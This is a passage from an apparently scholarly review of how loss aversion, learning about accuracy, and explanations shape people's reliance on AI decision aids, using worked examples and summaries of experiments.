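With λ = 2, advice to test lowers her threshold from 0.20 to 0.11, and advice not to test raises it to 0.33. Loss aversion makes her more likely to follow the AI in both cases. This effect is separate from what she learns from the advice, which p already includes.

The model's designers prove a general version of this result. A loss-averse user makes the same choices as a user with no loss aversion who expects an extra penalty for any mistake made by going against the AI's advice. The extra penalty is (λ − 1) times the mistake's ordinary penalty. With λ = 2, it is 1 for a needless test and 4 for a missed illness, so the extra pressure to follow advice is greatest for the most serious mistakes.

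The added reliance is harmful. Suppose the AI recommends testing and the doctor's estimate is 0.15. Testing then has an expected cost of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for not testing, but with λ = 2 she tests anyway. She understands the advice and still relies on it too much. In the model, stronger loss aversion of this kind can never lower the expected cost of her decisions. An AI that gives recommendations can even be worse than no AI, because she stops acting on information that only she has, such as how the patient looked when walking in. The effect is larger when the case is uncertain and vanishes when she is sure of the diagnosis.

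One remedy is for the AI to withhold its recommendation in some cases. If withholding it puts no pressure on the doctor, there is always a rule for when to do so that makes her decisions at least as good, on average, as either her unaided decisions or the AI's. When she already sees the AI's full risk score, an explicit recommendation gives her no new information and can only distort her choice.

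Some evidence from real decisions suggests that recommendations have this kind of effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that recommendations change what judges stand to lose by making certain decisions, as well as providing information. The model similarly predicts that a recommendation's extra pull changes decisions only in cases near the threshold.

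But this evidence doesn't show that the judges were loss averse. A judge who expects criticism for releasing someone against the algorithm's advice, or a doctor who fears a lawsuit, could have the same thresholds with λ = 1. A fixed burden for disagreeing, such as having to fill in a form, is easier to distinguish from loss aversion. If the form is enough trouble, a doctor will follow the AI even when she is certain it is wrong, whereas a doctor who is only loss averse will then overrule it because she has no loss to fear.

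This reference point has two implications for what happens after an error. First, the error may not feel like a loss. The emergency doctor followed the aid's advice when it missed the fracture, so her outcome matched her reference point, which is the outcome of following the advice. She may still be upset, but in the model she has lost nothing. The first claim in the loss-aversion chain, that she feels the missed fracture as a loss, would then be false.

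Second, loss aversion would keep a doctor following the AI's advice for longer. Suppose that before the AI makes an error, its advice to test raises her estimate of the probability of illness to 0.25. After the error, she trusts the AI less, and the same advice raises her estimate only to 0.15. With λ = 1, she stops testing, because 0.15 is below her threshold of 0.20. With any λ above about 1.42, her threshold is below 0.15 and she continues to follow the advice. More loss-averse users would therefore show a smaller drop in reliance, even though they had lost as much confidence in the AI as everyone else, and an explanation would have less reliance to restore.

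### Comparing with the user's own first judgement

Many users form an opinion before they see the advice, and may treat that opinion, rather than the AI's recommendation, as the normal course. The algebra is otherwise the same. If the doctor was inclined not to test, she follows advice to test only when p is above λ/(λ + 4). If she was inclined to test, she follows advice to skip the test only when p is below 1/(1 + 4λ). In this case, greater loss aversion (a higher λ) makes her rely more on her own judgement and less on the AI.

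This can also be harmful. Suppose she was inclined not to test, the AI recommends testing, and its advice brings her estimate of illness to 0.25. Testing then has an expected cost of 0.75, compared with 1.00 for not testing. But with λ = 2, her threshold for testing is 0.33, so she rejects good advice.

From this reference point, whether an AI's mistake is a loss depends on what the user thought beforehand. The emergency doctor agreed with the aid that the wrist was fine, so she would have done no better alone. If she had suspected a fracture and let the aid change her mind, the miss would have been a loss. Reliance should therefore fall further after a user gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one than after both make the same mistake, and the difference should be greater for people with a higher λ. An experimenter could test this by recording users' first judgements and comparing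 the two situations. The comparison would have to allow for learning, because a user who was right when the AI was wrong has also received evidence about which of them is more accurate.

An error might also change the reference point, though this is an inference from the model, not an experimental finding. Before the miss, the doctor may have treated the aid's reading as the default. Afterwards she may start reading each film herself and treat the aid's opinion as a proposed change to her own.

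Such a change would have a large effect on a decision about testing. A doctor with λ = 2 who had followed advice to test whenever p was above 0.11 would now follow it only when p was above 0.33, if she was first inclined not to test. If she estimated p at 0.25, she would go from following the advice to rejecting it without changing her opinion of the AI's accuracy. A doctor with λ = 1 would have a threshold of 0.20 both before and after the change, so with the same estimate she would continue to follow the advice.

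The gap between the two thresholds grows with λ, from about 0.13 when λ is 1.5 to 0.22 when λ is 2 and 0.35 when λ is 3. Loss aversion could therefore reduce reliance after an error, and reduce it more in more loss-averse users, as the second claim in the chain requires. But it could do so here only because the error changed the reference point. If the doctor had compared outcomes with her own judgement all along, her λ would have lowered her reliance before the error as well as after it.

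Some indirect evidence suggests that it matters when people see an algorithm's recommendation. In experiments on risk assessment and clinical imaging, people followed the recommendation more when they saw it at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement. Either a change of reference point or anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, would produce this result. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* is also relevant to reference points because it presents evidence that changing how a task is framed can make people more willing to delegate it to an AI.

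The order also matters for how researchers measure reliance. The weight of advice requires participants to give their own estimate first, which may lead them to treat their own judgement as the reference point. Loss-averse people might then resist the AI in the laboratory but follow it more than others in a clinic where the AI's answer appears first, so the correlation between λ and reliance might have opposite signs in the two settings.

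### Which users would an explanation win back?

Suppose that after an error, the doctors using an AI compare outcomes with their own first judgement. They are inclined not to test a patient, but the AI recommends testing. Its advice alone brings their estimate of the probability of illness to 0.25, and an explanation raises it to 0.30. The doctors all understand the explanation equally well and differ only in their loss aversion, λ.

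A doctor follows the advice when her estimate is above λ/(λ + 4), which is the same as

```
λ < 4p / (1 − p)
```

The explanation raises the right-hand side from 4 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 1.33 to 4 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 1.71. Doctors with λ below 1.33 would follow the advice without the explanation, and those with λ above 1.71 reject it even with the explanation, so the explanation changes the decisions only of doctors with λ between those values.

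The effect of the explanation is therefore zero for the least loss-averse users, positive for a group in the middle and zero again for the most loss averse. A study whose participants mostly had λ between 1 and 1.7 could find that explanations work better on more loss-averse people, while a study with participants between 1.4 and 3 could find that they work worse. Both results would be consistent with the same theory, and a researcher who fitted a straight line to the combined data might find no relationship.

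A designer's choice among the published estimates of λ determines whether they expect the explanation to affect a typical user's decision. A doctor with λ = 1.955, the average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, would reject the advice with or without the explanation. A doctor with λ = 1.4, which is within the range that *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports, would follow the advice only with the explanation. Many of the loss-tolerant people in Chapman and colleagues' surveys, with λ below 1, would follow it without the explanation.

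Which users change their minds also depends on the strength of the explanation and on the case. An explanation that raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.40 would persuade everyone with λ between 1.33 and 2.67. If it raised the estimate from 0.35 to 0.40, it would persuade only those with λ between 2.15 and 2.67. These differences could average out over a varied caseload. For example, if the doctors' estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and explanations raised each by up to 0.05, every doctor would change her decision in about 5% of cases. The cases would differ from doctor to doctor, but λ would not predict how often an explanation succeeded.

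The pattern differs again if the doctors still treat the AI's recommendation as the reference point. Suppose the AI recommends testing and an explanation raises their estimate from 0.10 to 0.15. Doctors with λ above 2.25 already follow the advice before the explanation. Those with λ below about 1.42 reject it even afterward, so the least loss-averse doctors are now the ones who remain unpersuaded. A designer who knew everyone's λ but not their reference point could not tell whether the most or the least loss-averse users would keep rejecting the advice.

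To test the theory, a researcher would need to know each person's λ, what they would have done without the AI, and how likely they thought the illness was before and after the explanation. The probability estimates matter most, because two people with the same λ may respond differently if one finds the explanation more convincing.

Correctly predicting who changes their mind would not show that they should. In the first example, testing was the better choice at both 0.25 and 0.30, so the explanation corrected underreliance in the doctors who changed their minds. But if the patient's real probability of illness were 0.10, a merely persuasive explanation would lead the same doctors to order a test that is not worth doing.

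### When people distort the stated probabilities

These calculations leave out the probability weighting in prospect theory, which changes the predictions even when λ stays the same. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied the theory's weighting function to the probabilities that an AI reports:

```
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
```

The calculation uses γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans. With that value, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, so people accurately told that an AI is right 90% of the time would rely on it less than they should.

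Nizri and colleagues tried to correct for the distortion by adjusting the displayed probabilities. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system can report 90% when the true figure is 80%. They tested this with forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. In the rain experiment, 150 online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel. Each person saw one of five versions, including uncorrected probabilities, calibrated ones (where it rains on about 80% of the days marked 80%), and calibrated ones adjusted for the distortion.

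In both experiments, decisions followed the model's predictions most closely when participants saw numbers that were both calibrated and corrected. Calibration alone did not achieve this. Reliance changed even though ratings of trust did not differ between the versions. A closer match is not necessarily an improvement, and the corrected numbers are no longer true probabilities, so they would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

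Probability weighting also changes which users an explanation would win back. When γ is the same for gains and losses, the doctor who was inclined not to test now follows the AI's advice if

```
λ < 4 × (p / (1 − p))^γ
```

With probability weighting (γ = 0.71), an explanation that raises p from 0.25 to 0.30 changes the decisions of doctors with λ between 1.83 and 2.19. Without weighting, the range was 1.33 to 1.71. The ranges do not overlap, so a researcher who measured λ but ignored probability weighting could look for the explanation's effect in the wrong doctors.

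## Can learning alone explain the loss of reliance?

In the testing example, even a doctor with λ = 1 stopped following the AI's advice, because its error made her think it was less accurate. If this kind of learning accounts for the whole drop in reliance, loss aversion is not needed to explain it.

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would dismiss the mistake if changing route had been their own idea, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that had suggested it. The driver loses 20 minutes either way, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference. Experience might explain it, because the driver has years of evidence about their own judgement and perhaps much less about the GPS.

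### How one error can reverse a preference

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about accuracy. Someone whose belief is Beta(a, b) estimates the accuracy at a / (a + b), as if they had already seen a right answers and b wrong ones. Each new right answer adds 1 to a, and each new wrong answer adds 1 to b. The larger a + b is, the more firmly they hold the estimate.

Suppose the emergency doctor is new to the X-ray aid and expects a lot from it on little evidence. Her belief about the aid is Beta(1.9, 0.1), an estimate of 0.95 with the weight of only two cases. Her belief about her own reading is Beta(14, 6), an estimate of 0.70 with the weight of 20 cases. Then she and the aid both miss the same fracture:

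```
              before               after one error
the aid       1.9 / 2 = 0.95       1.9 / 3 = 0.63
the doctor    14 / 20 = 0.70       14 / 21 = 0.67
```

The user and the aid made the same mistake, but she now thinks she is the better reader. If she follows whichever she thinks is more accurate, she stops relying on the aid. This calculation doesn't use the loss-aversion parameter λ.

Her estimate of the aid's accuracy falls so far because of the shape of her initial belief. Beta(1.9, 0.1) gives a probability of about 69% that the aid is right more than 99% of the time, and spreads the rest over much lower accuracies. One error cuts that 69% to about 1%.

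Learning explains the loss of reliance less well when a doctor has used the aid for weeks. If she had confirmed 40 correct readings before the miss, her estimate would fall only from 0.998 to 0.97, and she would have no reason to stop relying on the aid. If she stopped anyway, this kind of learning could not explain it, unless she suspected that something about the aid had changed and her earlier evidence no longer applied. But a doctor who rarely finds out whether a reading was right may have little evidence even after weeks of use, so she may still revise her first impression easily.

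In the same model, one correct reading after the miss raises the new user's estimate of the aid to 2.9 / 4 = 0.73, which is enough for her to rely on it again even if she reads that film correctly too. Returning to 0.95 takes 19 correct readings in a row. But her estimate rises only if she learns that the readings were correct. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research suggesting that people who don't follow an algorithm miss chances to observe its accuracy. A doctor who overrules the aid and sends no one for a second scan could stay at 0.63 indefinitely. Her avoidance would look like an emotional reaction to the miss, although she had only stopped collecting evidence.

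### What users infer from an error

The Beta model counts every error equally, but a user can learn more or less from an error depending on what she believes about machines. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect has the most to learn from its first failure. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular school mathematics questions correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Of the estimates for ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for the person.

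Only 3% of participants thought ChatGPT infallible, giving 100% for every question. The average estimate across all participants was 80%, close to its actual score of 82%. An accurate average can still include many estimates of 100%, each of which a single error would contradict.

People may also doubt that a machine will do better next time. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies and traces part of the aversion to a belief that algorithms do not learn from their mistakes.

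In the Beta model, a user who expects improvement gives an old error less weight. If the doctor counts the aid's miss as half an error because she expects its developer to correct the fault, her estimate falls only to 1.9 / 2.5 = 0.76, and she keeps following it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this with five experiments in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions for real money. Participants used algorithms labeled "learning" more than those without the label. The label benefits users only if the algorithm improves.

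Dreyfuss and Raux mainly studied a different inference, which they call human projection, in which people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. This makes failure on an easy task look especially bad. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 20%. If a teacher initially thinks a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a wrong answer to a hard question should lower the teacher's estimate of the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 27%. A wrong answer to an easy question should lower it to 5%.

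Treating failure on an easy question as stronger evidence of low ability is sound for students but can mislead people about AI. The 2023 version of ChatGPT in the study failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so an easy failure was no stronger evidence of low ability than a hard one. Participants still lowered their estimates more after easy failures, though the difference between the easy and hard questions in the study was modest, at about 5 percentage points.

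A field experiment found effects on use as well as belief. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot called Dewey had misunderstood the question. Half saw mistakes that a person might reasonably make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent wanted to know which brand to buy. The rest saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question by recommending baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

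The strange mistakes lowered parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable mistakes did. Of the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, and 1.3% went on to use the chatbot. Among those who saw reasonable mistakes, the figures were 49% and 3.3%. If users reacted only to the loss an error caused, both kinds of mistakes should have had the same effect, because the answers were equally useless. However, the parents were watching other people's conversations, so they had lost nothing.

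### Do errors on easy tasks cost more reliance?

Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern in their experiment with generated diagrams and registered the prediction in advance, but they did not find it. An easy diagram had only a few connected boxes, and a hard one had more boxes and sometimes a fork. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23 to use it, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16).

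Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, but the test was one-sided (p = 0.036), and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, while people who followed AI more closely did not. This fits a learning account, because people who know little about AI beforehand should learn more from what they see.

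The two studies' results may differ because the tool's errors were easier to predict in one than in the other. Anthis and colleagues presented the ten diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could notice where the tool failed, whether on the easy diagrams or the hard ones. The parents saw a few odd answers and had no way to tell which questions would produce another. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with weaknesses unlike a human's as long as those weaknesses are predictable.

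### Errors in one task and reliance in another

A user who treats an AI as having one general level of ability will judge it worse at one task after it makes an error in another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 people who played farmers forecasting how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a useful rule about which information mattered for the easy crop, but had to work out the relationship themselves for the hard one. They saw the AI's record on both crops, made practice forecasts, and then chose between their own forecast and the AI's for each crop in each of ten paid rounds.

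Some participants had an AI that was as accurate as possible on both crops, while others had one that made large systematic errors on one crop. The researchers also varied the natural noise in the crops' water needs, which was either small and constant or large and occasional.

| Crop on which the AI was accurate | Noise | Share delegated when the AI was also accurate on the other crop | Share delegated when it erred on the other crop |
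|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Occasional | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points with either kind of noise. Most participants would have done better to delegate more, so this was underreliance. A single estimate of the AI's ability across both crops explains the drop, and participants had some reason to form one because both tasks involved forecasting a crop's need for water.

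Learning alone does not explain the last row, where errors on the easy crop made people delegate the hard one *more*. Those participants also reported more confidence in the AI's forecasts for the hard crop. Perhaps those forecasts looked better next to the bad ones for the easy crop, but Erlei and colleagues did not expect this result or test an explanation for it. The 5-point drop with constant noise was not statistically significant.

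With occasional noise, the errors on the hard crop did not significantly change participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy one, or their confidence in it. They still delegated less, and rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall. This is some of the better evidence that reliance can fall without a matching fall in estimated accuracy. But with about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a small change in the estimates, and participants gave them only after making their decisions. Loss aversion doesn't obviously explain the drop in delegation either, because the errors on one crop did not change what participants stood to gain or lose by delegating the other.

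### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Trust often drops sharply after a failure and returns slowly over many successes. The curve resembles the value function, which is steeper for losses than for gains, and it's tempting to read it as loss aversion. But someone who gives successes and failures exactly equal weight would produce it too. If their estimate of the AI's accuracy is m and has the weight of n cases, then

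```
fall after a failure = m / (n + 1)
rise after a success = (1 − m) / (n + 1)
```

The fall after an error is m / (1 − m) times the rise after a success, where m is the user's estimate of the AI's success rate. At an estimate of 0.95, the fall is 19 times the rise, because the user expected a success and learns little from getting one. At 0.50 the two are equal, and below 0.50 successes have the larger effect. A fall larger than the rise is therefore little evidence of loss aversion unless it is more than m / (1 − m) times as large.

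In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) used a Beta model of trust that gives successes and failures separate weights. They fitted it to data from 39 people who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Most people gave failures more weight than successes, so a learning model that weights both equally does not describe them.

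Unequal weights have a lasting effect. For an AI that is right a share r of the time, trust eventually settles at

```
r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)
```

where w_s and w_f are the weights of a success and a failure. With equal weights, trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.90. With weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, it settles at 0.78 however long the person uses the AI. A long series of trials can thus distinguish a person who overweights failures from one who simply started with high expectations.

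Even this would not establish loss aversion, because a missed threat may be more memorable than a correct all-clear, or a user may suspect that for every failure she notices, she misses others. Participants also rated how reliable they thought the drones were, but Guo and Yang fitted their model to the trust ratings. Their result therefore does not show whether failures had too much influence on participants' estimates of the drones' accuracy or only on their trust.

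*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) separated an AI's failures from the user's losses. In the study, 200 people saw an AI's answers with its stated confidence and earned one cent each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right, so an AI error cost them nothing if they predicted it. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was too high in one group, too low in another and roughly appropriate in a third. In a fourth group, higher confidence meant that the AI was *less* likely to be right.

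Participants learned to correct for an AI's confidence when it was too high or too low. Over 50 trials, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% in the group with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% in the group with an underconfident one. Modelling their learning required different rates for the AI's successes and failures. Participants learned fastest from the most informative surprises, which are failures when the AI is overconfident and successes when it is underconfident. Under loss aversion, failures would have the larger effect in both groups.

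Learning was limited in the fourth group, where 44% of people did not reach 60% accuracy in the later trials. If some users can't learn an AI's pattern from experience, they might keep avoiding or following the AI for reasons unrelated to how they weigh losses.

### Slow recovery in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found a particularly slow recovery. Participants saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answers and its confidence in each. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. The AI's confidence was usually a good guide to whether its answer was right, but one group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run, and its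 bets stayed low through the 45 ordinary questions that followed. Bets fell less when the five answers were right but had low confidence.

A person who simply kept count of right and wrong answers would also have recovered slowly. In the ordinary questions, about a quarter of the answers were right and had a confidence of at least 70%, and no wrong answer had confidence that high. By the end, someone in the affected group would have seen about 19 answers with at least 70% confidence, of which about 14 were right and 5 were wrong, a success rate of 74%. Someone in the comparison group would have seen about 16 right and none wrong, so 45 good questions were not enough to erase the difference between the groups.

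The number of errors also affected users' bets in another experiment. One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine lowered them no more than five did. Diminishing sensitivity could explain this levelling off, but so could learning, because users learn less from each additional error.

When the AI gave some confidently wrong answers on only trivia or only mathematics questions, bets fell on both types, though the drop on the unaffected type was a little over half as large. A user who thought the AI had some general ability as well as a separate ability in each subject would bet this way.

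Estimated accuracy does not fully explain how much people bet in this game. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers judged the AI's answers correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the comparison group (92%). Yet they bet 5.3 cents on average, while the comparison group bet 6.8 cents. They may have feared another run of errors.

Loss aversion could also have kept bets low. Right and wrong bets won and lost equal amounts, so anyone who cared only about average winnings should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2) and the value function is otherwise linear, a person bets only when they are at least two-thirds sure. A drop in certainty from 80% to 60% would stop that person from betting, but someone with λ = 1 would still bet the full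 10 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not measure λ and left loss aversion to future work.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

If users are only learning, an explanation can restore reliance either by raising their estimate of the AI's accuracy or by showing them where it fails. If the new doctor learns that the aid missed the fracture because the film was underexposed, her estimate of its accuracy falls to 0.63 for underexposed films but stays at 0.95 for the rest.

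A plain accuracy figure should also restore her reliance. If she learns that the aid read 950 of 1,000 comparable films correctly, her estimate returns to 0.95 (951.9 / 1,003), even though nobody has told her why it missed the fracture. An explanation, however sympathetic or detailed, should have no effect if it changes neither her estimate of the aid's general accuracy nor her estimate for the film in front of her.

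Loss aversion should affect reliance even when users' estimates of the AI's accuracy are held fixed. To test this, an experimenter could show everyone a long record of the AI's performance, so that one more error hardly changes their estimates, and then have the AI make the same error for everyone. Half the participants would lose money because of the error, and the other half would only watch. Both groups see the same evidence, so learning predicts the same small drop in reliance. If the people who lost money relied on the AI less, and the gap varied with their loss aversion (λ), loss aversion would be a good explanation. A gap unrelated to λ would suggest another cause, such as regret or annoyance. The experimenter could repeat the comparison after an explanation to see whether λ still predicts who returns to the AI among people who now estimate its accuracy equally.

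The experimenter would have to ask for those estimates before people choose, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not do when they linked rejection of the model to lower confidence in it. People might also learn more from an error that loses them money, because it holds their attention. Loss aversion would then reduce reliance by lowering people's estimates of the model's accuracy, and an experiment that held those estimates fixed would miss that part of its effect. To detect it, the experimenter would need to check whether people with a higher λ lower their estimates more after losing money on the same error.

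## What do explanations do to reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

Persuading people to follow an AI again after an error is worthwhile only if they follow its correct advice. Most experiments on decision explanations show whether explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but don't study what happens after an error.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy stays flat

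Suppose the emergency doctor reads 100 wrist films with the aid, which is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 films) | 64 | 70 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 films) | 8 | 14 |
| Agrees with the aid overall | 72 | 84 |
| Reaches the right diagnosis | 76 | 76 |

With explanations, she agrees with the aid on 12 more films, and a designer who measured only agreement would conclude that the explanations had worked. But half of the extra agreement is with wrong advice, so she is no more accurate than before. For a yes-or-no decision with an AI that is right a share r of the time,

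```
change in accuracy = r × (change in reliance on right advice)
                     − (1 − r) × (change in reliance on wrong advice)
```

Accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise without the user getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If the aid is right 80% of the time and explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, her accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Always agreeing with the aid would raise it further, to 80%. Reporting how often she follows right advice and wrong advice separately avoids both problems.

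### Early experiments

Several studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies would have done better alone than people did with its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87%.

Bansal and colleagues instead used AIs that were about as accurate as their users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

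On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the doctor's table.

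On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and participants learned the correct answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes may have taught people to rely on the AI less, despite its persuasive explanations.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations of how a whole model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw practically the same predictions, but only some could see the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first experiment, people who saw a simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions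 no more closely than people using a complicated model whose formula was hidden.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and a second experiment found the same. The formula may have distracted them from the odd layout, because the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out unusual apartments. The researchers always put these apartments last so that a big mistake would not lower trust in later predictions. The experiments therefore can't show how seeing the formula affects reliance after such a mistake.

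Wrong advice can also leave people far worse off than no advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and an explanation chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working without it.

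Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, ask for it, or answer on their own first. These designs raised that figure from 8% to 27%. Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed (57%, against 56% with ordinary explanations), which implies that people also followed right advice slightly less often. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so the wrong advice alone might have caused the harm.

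On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, these designs mainly helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition, and it is an alternative to loss aversion for predicting who uses explanations well.

### When checking is cheaper than working out the answer

People may ignore the content of explanations because reading them closely isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain by catching a mistake.

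Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking always catches and corrects a mistake. Checking then earns the user an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents extra. A user should check if they would do the work for less than 10 cents, and otherwise accept the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough that the user would do it for less than 10 cents, so an explanation that takes as much work as solving the original problem will make no difference.

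The researchers tested this account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The results mostly fit the account:

- The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones.
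- A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", was harder to check and did no better than the AI's answer alone.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People followed wrong advice less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Need for cognition did not predict who benefited from explanations in the large mazes, so its value as a predictor may depend on the task.

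A highlighted path that runs through a maze wall is unusually clear proof of a mistake. The shaded patch on the X-ray shows the doctor where to look, but she still has to judge whether the bone is broken, so the patch saves her much less work than the highlighted path saves someone in a large maze.

By the same arithmetic, loss aversion could also affect whether users check explanations. If a user counts a wrong answer as a loss of 50 cents, checking is worth λ × 10 cents. If checking an explanation takes 15 cents' worth of effort, a user with λ = 2 would check it but a user with λ = 1 would not. More loss-averse users would then become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just following the AI more or less. But if users also count the effort as a loss, λ cancels and this difference disappears.

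An error could also make explanations more useful. A user who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time expects to gain 2.5 cents by checking. If a mistake raises that estimate to 20%, the expected gain rises to 10 cents, and an explanation the user used to ignore may be worth reading. These are inferences from the cost account. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure loss aversion, and they withheld feedback during the main task so that people's opinion of the AI would not change.

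### What the averages show

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no AI, but that adding explanations to the advice helped little. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation did not significantly change the result.

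A small average gain in performance could mean that explanations rarely change decisions, or that they change many decisions, some for the better and some for the worse, as in the doctor's table.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. But higher trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether medical images were correctly aligned. They trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, but they were 68% accurate with explanations and 71% accurate without them.

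*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that users could explore by chatting with an assistant. People with more trust in the AI followed its advice more, but were less likely to keep a correct answer when it disagreed. Overreliance rose with explanations, and the analysis suggests that greater trust and a feeling of understanding were part of the reason.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations significantly improved the accuracy of 108 people's decisions about managing diabetes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) told people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses at predicting incomes in *Beyond Predictions*, and their trust then matched its performance more closely. The learning account predicts that kind of benefit.

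People can also outperform a model whose errors follow a pattern. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen, 2026), 42 people received explanations of such a model and, on average, made better predictions than it did. Both groups had help with the explanations, one from a chatbot and the other from a set of questions and answers, so comparing them can't show how well people would have done without that help.

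### The same kind of explanation can work in one task and fail in another

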